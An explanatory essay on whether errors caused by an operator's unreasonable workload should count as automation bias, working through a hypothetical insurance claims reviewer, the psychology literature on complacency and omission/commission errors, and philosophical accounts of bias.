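# Whether errors caused by unreasonable operator workload count as automation bias

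## What automation bias means and how workload enters it

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output, or its lack of output, as a shortcut in place of careful checking. Psychologists who worked with airline pilots named it in the 1990s, after computers had taken over much of the cockpit work, and researchers have since found it among radiologists, pathologists and medical students writing prescriptions. It matters wherever an organisation relies on human review to catch software errors, because a reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes adds little protection. Most lists of its causes include workload, the combined demands of an operator's tasks on their time and attention. A philosophical account from 2026 nevertheless excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload.

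Suppose a health insurer uses software to recommend whether to pay each claim, and requires a human reviewer to approve every recommendation. The reviewer receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. Properly checking one against the patient's file takes six minutes, so she has time for at most 80 checks. Late in the shift, the software recommends refusing to pay for an operation, although a surgeon's letter in the file shows that the policy covers it. The reviewer approves the refusal without opening the file.

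Is this automation bias, or did she have too much work? An insurer that blames automation bias will probably retrain her or redesign her screen, while one that blames the workload will hire more reviewers or shorten the queue. Real cases like hers can have far higher stakes. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites reports about Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in the Gaza war to list potential targets. According to those reports, analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a target before approving it.

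### The original definition

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who introduced the term in 1996, described automation bias as a tendency to treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A cue is anything the aid presents to the operator, such as an alarm, a recommendation or a ticked item on a checklist. A missing alarm also counts, since operators take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer with little effort. Here it replaces vigilant information seeking, which for a pilot means scanning the instruments and comparing them with one another, and for the insurer's reviewer means opening the file. This work is usually called verification, which means checking an aid's output against other information before accepting it.

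The definition rests on the hypothesis that people spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. In a 2000 paper summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and other co-workers argued that automation bias comes more from limits on how much people can process than from a belief that the machine knows better. A rival account attributes it to overtrust, which means trusting an aid more than its reliability warrants. If the reviewer has no particular faith in the software, her approval is easier to explain by a wish to save effort than by overtrust.

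Even so, the 1996 wording does not settle her case, because "replacement" can be read in two ways. She could not have checked every claim, so one can argue that for most of them there was no check for the software to replace. One can also argue that people tend to take shortcuts when they are short of time, and that approving a file without opening it is clearly a shortcut.

Later definitions changed which cases count as automation bias. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two co-authors applied the term to the errors that result from the shortcut, so only the reviewer's wrong approvals can count. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls automation bias "a flawed decision process", which the reviewer may have shown on every file she left unopened, including the many where the software was right. Calling the process flawed also requires a standard for judging it.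 With 480 minutes for 400 claims, she had to leave most files unopened, so any flaw would have to lie in which files she opened and how many.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. One is the commission error, in which an operator follows an aid's wrong advice. The standard example comes from a flight simulator study, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992). During a simulated engine fire, an electronic checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, while only 25% made the same mistake with a paper checklist.

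These percentages probably rest on very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what appears to be the same simulation, with twelve airline crews and three checklists, one on paper and two electronic. If the crews were split evenly, four used each checklist, so 75% would be three crews and 25% would be one. The paper group is still a useful comparison. It faced the same emergency, so the demands of the fire alone do not explain the gap. Some crews also shut down the wrong engine without any electronic prompting, so the electronic checklist may not have caused every error in the group that used it.

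An omission error occurs when an operator fails to act on a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka tested whether such errors are more than ordinary lapses of attention. In a simulated flying task, eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and reported each time they passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events, and the students knew that it could fail. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

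Both groups did the same tasks and rated them equally difficult, so a difference in workload is an unlikely explanation. The students without the monitor scored nearly perfectly, which also shows that an attentive person could catch these events under that workload. Nobody can apply this test directly to the insurer's reviewer, because no colleague has worked through the same 400 claims in the same eight hours without the software.

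Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both following an aid without verifying its advice and following it despite contrary indications from other sources. Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias itself in a similar way. They call it weak when the operator never consults the contradicting evidence, and strong when the operator has attended to that evidence and follows the aid anyway. The insurer's reviewer never saw the surgeon's letter, so any automation bias on her part could only be weak. Lack of time is a much better explanation for not consulting evidence than for ignoring it after seeing it. It may still explain some strong cases, since overruling software can also take time, for instance where the reviewer has to write a justification each time she disagrees.

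### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, so that its failures go unnoticed. A plant operator who checks an automated process hourly when the procedure requires a check every ten minutes is complacent in this sense, even if nothing goes wrong. The concept grew out of supervisory work, in which a person watches a system that runs by itself, while the concept of automation bias grew out of decisions people make with the help of an automated aid.

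Omission errors involve both complacency and automation bias. Someone who misses a fault because no alarm sounded has watched too little and has also relied on the silence instead of checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. It described complacency as occurring under "multiple-task load", where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Workload is therefore already part of the usual description of complacency, which makes it harder to argue that an error should be called something else because the load was heavy.

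Whether the reviewer was complacent depends on the standard. The insurer's rules require a check on every claim, and anyone with her workload would soon count as complacent by that standard. If the standard is what a reviewer can do in eight hours, she was complacent only if she opened fewer files than she could have, or opened the wrong ones.

### Workload, time pressure and overload

Time pressure is narrower than workload. It is a shortage of time for a particular task, and an operator can feel it with only one task to do, as a pilot does with half a minute to respond to a fire. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied it with a simulated planning job in which people matched missiles to missions and the timing requirements changed towards the end. They expected that people short of time would rely more on the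 automation to cope with the added workload. Under this hypothesis, reliance is a way of managing demand and need not be a lapse.

It is fairly clear that time pressure reduces checking. Mosier reports a study in which pilots had to diagnose a problem from cockpit information, some of it contradictory. They responded to conflicts by taking longer and checking more. When they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, though, they searched much less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were less accurate. This finding alone does not establish that the pilots let an automated cue replace the checks they skipped.

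An operator is overloaded when the workload exceeds what they could handle even by working well. For a queue of similar items, this happens when *n* × *c* is greater than *T*, where *n* is the number of recommendations, *c* is the minutes each proper check takes and *T* is the length of the shift in minutes. For example, a reviewer is overloaded if properly checking every recommendation would take 2,400 minutes and the shift lasts 480.

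An overload error is one that the operator could not have avoided by checking properly, given the time and attention available. A reliance error is one that the operator made because she let the aid replace a feasible check. The opening case does not fit neatly under either definition. The operator had 480 minutes and needed only six to find the surgeon's letter, so she could have checked that one claim, though not all 400. Opening this file would have meant leaving another unopened, perhaps one that also contained a mistake. It is also possible that she had stopped opening files altogether and would have approved the refusal even on a quiet day, in which case the overload was real but made no difference to what she did.

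### What the definitions require

Definitions written for policy and industry tend to leave out the shortcut and refer to over-reliance instead. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), define automation bias as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. In their account, users prefer the system's recommendation despite contradicting evidence only "in severe instances". They explain over-reliance partly as delegating more responsibility to a system than its designers intended. The reviewer meets that description, because the insurer's software was supposed to advise her but in practice decided the claim. But they also refer to excessive trust and a cognitive bias, and a reviewer who distrusts the software but approves its output because the queue is long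 shows neither.

Kahn and colleagues leave this question open. They note that workload and time constraints can worsen or reduce automation bias, but they place such factors outside the scope of their brief. However, they also say that an organisation's training, procedures and policies can build automation bias into its work. A quota of 400 claims a shift looks very much like such a policy, so the reviewer's error would tend to count as automation bias.

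Corporate usage is looser still. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Salesforce as saying that automation bias occurs when users "overly trust AI outputs without critical analysis". The review also includes Palantir's argument that, after long inactivity, people who supervise autonomous vehicles cannot reasonably be ready to step in when the automation fails. It puts this argument in its section on overreliance, even though the problem Palantir describes is a demand no one could meet.

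In medicine, *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) counts it as automation bias when a clinician defers to a system although independent judgment would have reached a different, correct conclusion. The reviewer's case clearly fits, because the letter would have settled the matter. The paper describes the bias as most dangerous when the operator is short of time and the task is demanding. In that description, time pressure is a condition under which automation bias occurs, and nothing in it suggests that enough pressure would turn the error into something else.

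The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a requirement by defining automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". A strict reading excludes the reviewer, who could hardly discount a letter she had not read. The report's examples are broader. They include people who overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and an experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. The report therefore counts as automation bias at least some errors that depend on how much effort a correction takes, although extra effort in an experiment is very different from a queue that nobody could clear.

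Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, had already partly closed this gap in 2004. In her definition, which Jovchevski and colleagues quote, the bias occurs when a person "disregards or does not search for contradictory information" in light of a computer's solution that the person has accepted as correct. Not searching is enough, so the unopened file counts against the reviewer. The definition also requires that the person accepted the solution as correct. The reviewer clicked to approve the refusal, but neither the insurer's records nor most experiments would show whether she believed it was correct or had no view and no time to form one.

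For Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias also requires contradicting evidence that the operator could reach without unreasonable burden. The reviewer needed six minutes to reach it, which is little time for one claim but a lot with 399 others in the queue.

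## The case for leaving overload errors out

That six-minute check is where the argument for exclusion begins. Jovchevski and colleagues argue for it in only a few sentences and a footnote, in a paper mostly about why it is wrong to defer to a machine against the evidence. Taken together, these passages give an argument in four steps:

1. An error is automation bias only if the operator had access to evidence that contradicted the aid.
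2. An operator has access to such evidence only if she could recognise the contradiction with optimal cognitive effort and the expertise her role requires, and without unreasonably high costs.
3. An unreasonable workload can make those costs unreasonably high.
4. An error that results from an unreasonable workload can therefore fall outside automation bias, even when evidence against the aid existed.

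To support the first step, Jovchevski and colleagues compare two pilots who follow the same automated navigation instruction. The first pilot's instruments visibly contradict the instruction, while the second pilot has no evidence against it. Only the first pilot is a candidate for automation bias. This seems right, because checking would not have helped the second pilot. It also fits the definitions from Cummings and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

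The second step needs more care because "access" could mean several things. An operator might be aware of the evidence, have a procedure for obtaining it, or be able to recognise that it conflicts with the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues use the third meaning. The surgeon's letter passes this test, since any competent reviewer who read it would see the conflict. It could be inaccessible to her only because of the effort needed to get to it. Jovchevski and colleagues call evidence "practically inaccessible" when that effort is unreasonable, and they name design and workload as possible reasons.

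The third step depends on whether the time that counts is the time to open this one file or the time to open every file in the queue. Opening this file takes six minutes, which is reasonable when someone's operation depends on it, but a reviewer can't open the file for every claim in one shift. The step works only if the whole queue counts, because otherwise no number of other claims could make this letter inaccessible. But counting the whole queue has the awkward result that every letter is also inaccessible to a reviewer who opens no files at all, even though she had time to open 80.

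### Weak bias, strong bias and negligence

The access condition mainly affects what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, in which the operator never consults the contradicting evidence. Their example is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and co-workers, in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system increased commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3%, compared with no advice. One reason given for the commission errors was that students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong. Since these scenarios were simple, the students could probably have looked it up.

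In strong automation bias, the operator has already attended to the contradicting evidence. In one experiment, for example, pathologists gave up correct estimates for an AI's wrong ones. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a trust game that Klingbeil and co-workers ran in 2024. Players studied another player's record, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

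Lack of access cannot explain these choices, because the players had seen the record and formed a judgment before the advice arrived. If overload excuses any strong cases, it must be for another reason. Jovchevski and colleagues hint at one in their footnote about operators who have verified contrary information but lack the time to act on it.

Another reason the authors exclude overload errors is that they regard weak automation bias as negligent. By negligence they mean a culpable failure to take the care that a situation reasonably demands, which exposes other people to avoidable harm. An operator can be negligent without intending harm if she ought to have known better, given the knowledge available to her and the duties of her role.

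Negligence in this sense presupposes that the operator could have checked. A situation cannot reasonably demand more work than fits in a shift, and a harm is not avoidable for someone who could not have prevented it. The authors similarly accept that deferring to a system that reliably outperforms people can be rational, particularly where a check is impossible or would take unreasonably long. If weak automation bias always involves negligence, and an overloaded operator who did her best was not negligent, her error cannot be weak automation bias.

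This argument is vulnerable because it assumes that weak automation bias always involves negligence. Jovchevski and colleagues say in their introduction that weak automation bias implies negligence, but elsewhere they say only that it can amount to negligence or is plausibly associated with it. If it is only sometimes negligent, an operator can show it without being at fault, and a good excuse such as overload would clear her of blame without changing what we call the error.

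Another reason to exclude overload errors is practical, since the usual remedies for automation bias need time to work. Skitka and her co-workers found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but accountability does not give an operator more time. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend "Reflection Machines", which question the operator about a recommendation before she acts on it, but they concede that she needs at least a little time to reflect. The insurer's reviewer has 72 seconds for each claim, so a Reflection Machine would probably just slow her down.

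The authors also propose "defeaters", signals in the system that show the operator why a recommendation may be wrong. They worry that too many could overload her, but a good one might display the key sentence of the surgeon's letter beside the recommendation to refuse payment. If that cut each check from six minutes to one, she could check all 400 claims in 400 minutes. A change to the screen would then solve what looked like a staffing problem, so we cannot reliably tell overload from automation bias by asking which remedy works.

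### Deference under institutional pressure

Jovchevski and colleagues exclude another group of cases for a related reason. They cite Gravett (2023) for a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many respondents did not think the tools particularly reliable for predicting behaviour but preferred to use them anyway, because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions.

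Doctors can face similar pressure from NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. According to Pozzi (2023), doctors who prescribe outside its recommendations may be flagged as "overprescribers", which puts their reputations and in some cases their licences at risk.

The paper describes this kind of deference as morally troubling but attributes it to institutional incentives instead of automation bias. Overload looks similar in that neither the judge nor the reviewer needs to trust the machine. The judge follows the score because disagreeing is risky, and the reviewer follows the software because she doesn't have time to disagree. However, the judge can still read the case and decide differently, at some risk to their career, whereas the reviewer cannot check all 400 claims no matter what she is willing to risk. The judges' case therefore supports the idea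 that outside pressure can explain deference, but it doesn't show that the pressure made checking impossible.

Institutional pressure is also hard to separate entirely from automation bias. Later in the same paper, Jovchevski and colleagues argue that organisations can produce the bias. For example, operators who have to write a long justification whenever they depart from a recommendation may gradually lose confidence in their own judgment and start to treat the system as the authority.

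These two claims are compatible if what matters is whether the pressure causes the error directly or by changing what the person believes. A judge who thinks the score is poor but follows it to protect their career is responding directly to an incentive. If they follow it for so long that they come to believe it over the case file, they have acquired a bias, even though an incentive started the process. The same may be true of workload. After a year of long queues, the insurer's reviewer might come to assume that the software is right and stop opening files even on quiet days. Excluding errors caused directly by overload would not exclude her errors on those days.

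### What kind of thing a bias is

Jovchevski and colleagues begin their analysis with two philosophical accounts of bias. Excluding overload errors follows much more easily from the one that Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, set out in a 2022 book. Kelly understands bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, so random mistakes do not count. His article *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* applies this account to "paradigmatic cases of bias". A referee who favours one team, for instance, systematically departs from a norm of impartiality.

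Suppose the norm for the insurer's reviewer is to check as well as her time allows. If she spends the whole shift checking and gets through 80 claims, she has met the norm, and her mistakes on the other 320 are not bias. Jovchevski and colleagues want to exclude such mistakes. Doing so relies on an additional premise, that a norm cannot require more of someone than she can do. This premise is plausible, but it is not part of Kelly's definition.

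The answer changes if the norm is truth or accuracy, which Kelly counts as a norm in *Bias*, according to a critic who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. By that standard, the insurer's reviewer is biased however long her queue is, because her mistakes are systematic. She repeats the software's error every time she approves a wrong recommendation without opening it. The critic denies that accuracy is a genuine norm of this kind. People who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were fitting their beliefs to the evidence they had, and it seems wrong to call them biased for it.

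The critic also imagines a basketball referee who always mistakes one type of foul for another, equally often for both teams. This referee systematically breaks the rules, but he seems incompetent rather than biased. Both examples are fairly convincing and support the case for leaving overload errors out. If the norm is to fit one's decisions to the evidence one has, an overloaded reviewer may well be meeting it, since for most claims the recommendation is the only evidence she has had time to see.

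Kelly's other views make the exclusion less secure. In the abstract of a talk called *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, he says that people can count as biased because of their social environment, even if their own thinking works impeccably. A work queue may not be the kind of environment he has in mind. But he also says that rationality can sometimes require a person to be biased, in the critical sense of the word, so having an excellent reason for doing something does not rule out bias. Approving most files unopened might be an example, if it is both biased and the most sensible policy open to an overloaded reviewer.

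On the other account, calling something a bias is not in itself a criticism. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, starts from underdetermination, the problem that our evidence usually fits more than one conclusion. She defines a bias as an assumption that does not come from the evidence and that systematically narrows the possible conclusions. In her example, a shaded circle printed on a flat page looks like a bump or a hollow. The image on the retina fits a bump, a hollow or a flat surface, and the visual system settles on one by assuming that light comes from above. That assumption is usually true outdoors but misleads us here.

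The insurer's reviewer faces the same sort of problem when she leaves a file closed. The software may have recommended refusing payment because the policy doesn't cover the claim, or because the software made a mistake. She reaches a decision by assuming that the software is right. The less time she has, the more of her decisions depend on this assumption, so on Johnson's account we should especially expect bias when she is overloaded. The account gives no reason to leave her errors out. Johnson says that the account needs a further theory to separate good biases from harmful ones. Under that theory, the reviewer would still be biased, but an unreasonable workload could affect whether she deserves criticism for it.

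This creates a difficulty for Jovchevski and colleagues, who divide explanations of automation bias in roughly the same way, into shortcuts and overtrust. Weak automation bias belongs mostly with the shortcuts. Johnson connects her neutral account with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who sees such shortcuts as useful adaptations to a complicated world. But Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias negligent, which makes sense only if the operator has fallen short of some norm. To exclude overload errors, they need something like Kelly's account, even though the behaviour fits Johnson's description fairly well.

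Philosophers have not settled which account is better. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025), a reply to Johnson and two other critics, argues that many paradigmatic biases are not best understood as responses to underdetermined evidence. Strong automation bias seems to support this view, at least where the evidence is clear. A reviewer who has read the surgeon's letter knows that the policy covers the operation and doesn't need an assumption to reach that conclusion.

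Philosophers also disagree about whether "bias" always implies criticism. Kelly allows a neutral sense, in which a coin is biased if it lands heads too often. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against recognising such a sense. If Berker is right, calling an overloaded operator biased always criticises her, which is a good reason not to do it. If Kelly is right, we could call her decisions biased towards the software, as a coin is biased towards heads, without criticising her. Psychologists who compare error rates with and without an aid may need only this neutral sense. Leaving overload errors out is therefore easier to defend when criticising operators than when measuring what they do.

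### Workload on both sides of the line

An obvious objection is that Jovchevski and colleagues use workload in two incompatible ways. Following Parasuraman and Manzey, they list workload and time constraints among the factors that affect how much automation bias occurs. Soon afterwards, they suggest that an error caused by an unreasonable workload doesn't count as automation bias. If a heavy workload increases the bias, it seems strange that an even heavier one should rule it out.

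The best reply is that a condition can make a fault more likely up to a point and impossible beyond it. Tiredness makes a night guard more likely to neglect his rounds, but a guard who has collapsed from exhaustion is not neglecting them. With 70 claims in the queue, the insurer's reviewer needs 420 of her 480 minutes to check everything. She can do it, but she has little time to spare and will be tempted to skip some files. With 400 claims, she could not check them all however hard she tried. Workload can therefore cause automation bias in the shorter queue and be a reason to exclude errors in the longer one.

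This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it has a strange result if the cutoff is exactly the amount of work that fits into a shift. Suppose the reviewer has time to check 80 claims a day but opens only ten files. If she receives 80 claims, any errors among the 70 unopened files may count as automation bias, because she could have checked them all. If she receives 81, none of her errors would count, even though her habit is the same. One extra claim shouldn't make that difference, so the exclusion must apply only to loads well above the limit, or only to some of the errors made above it.

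### The missing threshold

Jovchevski and colleagues write that errors due to an unreasonable workload "can be considered to fall outside the concept of automation bias", but they do not say how far above the limit a workload has to be to count as unreasonable. This wording permits the exclusion without requiring it. Their footnote on Lavender is firmer, but it too depends on whether it is unreasonable to suppose that the operators had enough time. Two researchers who accept everything in the paper could therefore classify the same error differently.

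Many useful concepts have no precise boundary. Courts decide whether people took reasonable care without first setting a required number of minutes. A queue of 400 claims, with time to check only 80, is a clear case of unreasonable workload on almost any view, even though a queue of 90 would be hard to judge. The objection shows that the exclusion is incomplete, which is a less serious fault than being wrong.

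I would be a mistake, however, to treat the missing threshold as a number that somebody could simply look up.

Whether six minutes is reasonable depends on what is at stake. It seems reasonable for an operation and excessive for a claim worth a few dollars. Two reviewers with the same queue and state of mind could then behave in the same way, and only one would show automation bias. That is acceptable if "automation bias" expresses a judgment about how people ought to work, but odd if it names a psychological tendency.

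### Errors with two sufficient causes

An error is hardest to classify when the operator would have accepted the advice even with plenty of time. Suppose the insurer's reviewer stopped opening files months ago, and a diligent colleague given the same 400 claims would have run out of time before reaching the one with the surgeon's letter. Either the reviewer's habit or the workload would have been enough to produce the error.

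The usual test for a cause is whether the error would have happened without it. This case is what philosophers call overdetermination, because the operator's workload and her habit would each have produced the error without the other. Neither therefore passes the test, although together they plainly explain what happened.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe the exclusion in two ways, and the difference matters here. When they refer to errors that occur "due to" an unreasonable workload, they mean errors the workload caused, and the reviewer's error has another sufficient cause. When they discuss access, they ask only whether the evidence was within reasonable reach. If the length of the queue put the letter out of reach, her error is excluded whatever she would have done with more time.

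Their best reply is to distinguish a tendency from the errors it produces, and to consider whether the operator had access to information that would have revealed the error. A pilot who never looks at his instruments has a bad habit, but if the instruments agree with a wrong instruction, his following it is not an example of automation bias. Similarly, the reviewer may have a strong tendency to rely on the software without this particular error being an instance of it. The insurer could test for the tendency by giving her 60 claims for a day and counting how many files she opens. Without such a test, it might spend heavily to shorten the queue and find that she still approves everything.

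The comparison with the pilot is limited because the surgeon's letter, unlike his instruments, could have helped her. She had time for 80 checks and made none, so she could have opened this file without giving up a check on any other. It is hard to accept that the letter was unavailable to her. There is a much better case for excluding the error of her colleague, who spent the whole shift checking and never got to the claim.

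## The case for counting them: workload as a cause of the bias

That colleague was neither lazy nor careless, which makes it awkward to count her overload error as automation bias. The argument for counting it anyway is that people take mental shortcuts because their time and attention are limited. A heavy workload uses up both, so that is when we should most expect shortcuts. On this view, the 400 claims explain why she relied on the software, but they are no reason to deny that she did.

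Psychologists reason this way about other biases. Researchers testing whether people rely on a stereotype may ask them to remember a string of digits while judging someone. Remembering the digits takes up attention, which can make people rely on the stereotype more. We would usually still call the judgment biased, even though the person was busy.

Besides, workload only partly explains the colleague's error. Lack of time explains why she left the file closed, but not why she then refused the claim. Without the software she might have paid it, guessed, or left it for the next day. She refused it because the software recommended refusal, and on all 320 files she leaves closed, she will be wrong exactly when the software is. This is probably the best argument for counting such errors as automation bias, because it connects even a blameless error to the software. An opponent could reply that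 following a usually accurate recommendation was sensible. That is a good defence of her decision, but anyone who makes it nearly concedes that the recommendation replaced a check.

### The cognitive miser

Mosier and Skitka based their account of automation bias on the "cognitive miser" hypothesis from social psychology, which holds that people avoid mental effort where they can. Following an aid that is usually right takes little effort, while checking it takes more and rarely changes the outcome.

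The hypothesis fits the insurer's reviewer better than it fits some participants in the early experiments. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and her co-workers at first found that a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed advice that contradicted other information, but all the relevant data in that work were easy to see. Skitka's group argued that attention and effort matter far more than such beliefs when information is harder to obtain. The reviewer needs six minutes to find and read the surgeon's letter, so effort should matter a great deal.

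However, the word "miser" suggests someone who could make more effort but prefers not to. In an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka said that "people like to take short cuts", and the article put this under the heading "cognitive laziness". That describes a reviewer who opens no files, but not her colleague who worked as hard as she could. To cover both, the argument has to rest on limited capacity, which Skitka and her co-workers also emphasised.

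Some of the evidence comes from people who could have put in more effort. In her NASA report, Skitka describes a second experiment with the simulated flying task, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Students whose training covered omission and commission errors and how to avoid them made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The extra training did not make the task lighter, so people could have avoided at least some of these errors under the same workload.

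A second crew member made no significant difference, although one might expect two people to have more attention to give than one. The comparison isn't perfect, because the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Omission errors are different, because the training did not reduce them. Avoiding them requires constant watching, and the students may have had little attention left for that. These results give good support for counting the errors of the reviewer who opens nothing, but they provide much less evidence about her colleague's errors.

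### The integrated attentional model

Parasuraman and Manzey made workload part of the process that leads to automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they proposed a single model for complacency and automation bias. They based it partly on experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing manual tasks.

The model starts with "complacency potential", a person's tendency to be less attentive when working with a particular automated system. It depends partly on the system, including how reliable it has been, and partly on the person, including their attitude to technology and confidence in their own abilities. A person can have a high complacency potential without lapsing. The insurer's reviewer, for example, may have one simply because the software has been right for months, but still open every file.

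Whether she checks the software's work depends on circumstances such as her workload, the other tasks competing for her attention and her own state at the time. With a short queue, she may check everything despite her confidence in the software. With a long one, she is more likely to turn her attention elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey call this an attentional bias, and it is central to their model. Because of it, she may never open the file, or may look at the letter without taking it in.

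The next step is a loss of situation awareness: the operator no longer has an accurate picture of what is going on. The reviewer doesn't know what the surgeon wrote or what the policy covers. This has no visible effect while the software is right, because her approvals are then right too, but it leads to an error when the software is wrong.

In the model, workload comes before the attentional bias, which comes before the error. By the time the reviewer approves the wrong refusal, the long queue has already helped turn her attention away from the files. It would be strange to accept workload as a cause of the bias and then use it to show that no bias occurred.

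The model also has two feedback loops. If an operator pays less attention and nothing seems to go wrong, her complacency potential rises, and she becomes less likely to check next time. If the automation fails and she notices, her trust falls and so does her complacency potential. The insurer's reviewer might not notice a failure for a long time, because a patient who appeals against a refusal probably does so weeks later, and a different department may handle the appeal. Long queues could therefore make the reviewer complacent without giving her much chance to learn from her mistakes.

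Workload may interfere with that learning as well. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) raises the possibility that busy operators stop keeping track of how well the automation performs and rely on their earlier judgments of it. This is a conjecture about busier workplaces, since the study's participants had only one task, classifying vessels. If it is correct, a reviewer who was too busy to check the software in January may still be relying in June on an opinion of it that she formed before January.

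The loops show that overload can produce automation bias, which is a weaker claim than that every overload error is already an example of it. Someone who wants to count overload errors can argue that excluding them leaves out the start of a process and counts only its later stages. But the start of a habit need not be an instance of it. A patient who takes painkillers for a broken leg may later become dependent on them, but we would not call taking them in the first week dependence.

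### Overtrust and missing knowledge

Parasuraman and Manzey also partly support the other side, because they attribute the shift of attention to overtrust. Jovchevski and colleagues quote them as describing complacency and automation bias as responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system". The diligent colleague may think the software is poor and leave files closed only because her shift has ended. If automation bias requires overtrust, her error does not count as automation bias.

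This requirement seems too strong, though. Skitka asked the students who had used the automated monitor how reliably it announced events, and their average estimate was about 81%, when the true figure was 94%. Their estimates suggest that they trusted the monitor too little, yet they had missed far more of the unannounced events than students who worked without it. Their result is still a standard demonstration of automation bias.

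An average may hide students who did overtrust the monitor. Students who made more errors also tended to agree more strongly that the monitor made their responses more accurate and let them offload responsibility. But a person can believe an aid is useful and leave the work to it while knowing that it makes mistakes. That seems closer to reliance than to overtrust, and it plausibly describes a reviewer with 400 claims.

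Workload and trust can have opposite relationships with performance. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) examined how well people resolved conflicts that automation had missed. Participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve such a conflict for each unit their workload rose above their own average, and 1.36 times more likely for each unit their trust rose. Neither relationship appeared in comparisons between participants.

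These failures don't seem to result from overtrust. They could be automation bias without overtrust, or ordinary overload without bias, and we can't tell which from the figures alone. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since people who are coping well may come to trust the system more and feel less burdened.

Another part of the model offers better support for excluding errors caused by workload. Parasuraman and Manzey do not count the same errors as automation bias when operators make them because they lack the knowledge to check. Suppose a trainee at the insurer cannot understand the surgeon's letter and follows the software. She had no way of checking, so it would be odd to say that she let the software replace her own checking. If her error is excluded because she lacks the knowledge to check, then arguably the error of an operator who lacks the time should be excluded too.

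This precedent is useful but covers only some overload errors. The trainee could not check this claim even if it were the only one in the queue, while the reviewer could check any claim she chose, just not all of them. Lack of time is much more like lack of knowledge when there isn't time for even one check, as when a pilot has thirty seconds to respond to a fire and needs a minute to compare the instruments. The pilot has a good case for the same exemption as the trainee, but the reviewer's case is weaker, particularly if she made no checks at all.

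### What reviews mean by "mediator"

Reviews generally treat workload as increasing automation bias. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) selected 74 studies from 13,821 papers and listed workload, task complexity and time constraint as "environmental mediators" that strain people's cognitive resources.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, go further in their summary of earlier work. They say that people with a high workload shift their attention to manual tasks and neglect the automation. Citing a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, they also identify cognitive overload as the most significant factor that keeps people from verifying an aid's output adequately, "thereby increasing" automation bias. The harder the output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it unduly. This is very close to the insurer's case, and Romeo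 and Conti count the result as automation bias. However, they treat automation bias and complacency as interchangeable for simplicity, so they were probably not trying to define either concept precisely.

The word "mediator" makes these reviews harder to use as evidence. In statistics, a mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is the mediator. A moderator, or effect modifier, changes how strong the effect is, as a patient's age might change how well the drug works. Workload would be a mediator in the strict sense if introducing the software changed how much work the reviewer had and this change led to her errors.

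The reviews do not keep to these meanings. Goddard (2012) calls such factors "effect modifiers" in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, the doctoral thesis that reports the same review at greater length. Romeo and Conti list experience among the mediators and immediately add that it acts as a moderator.

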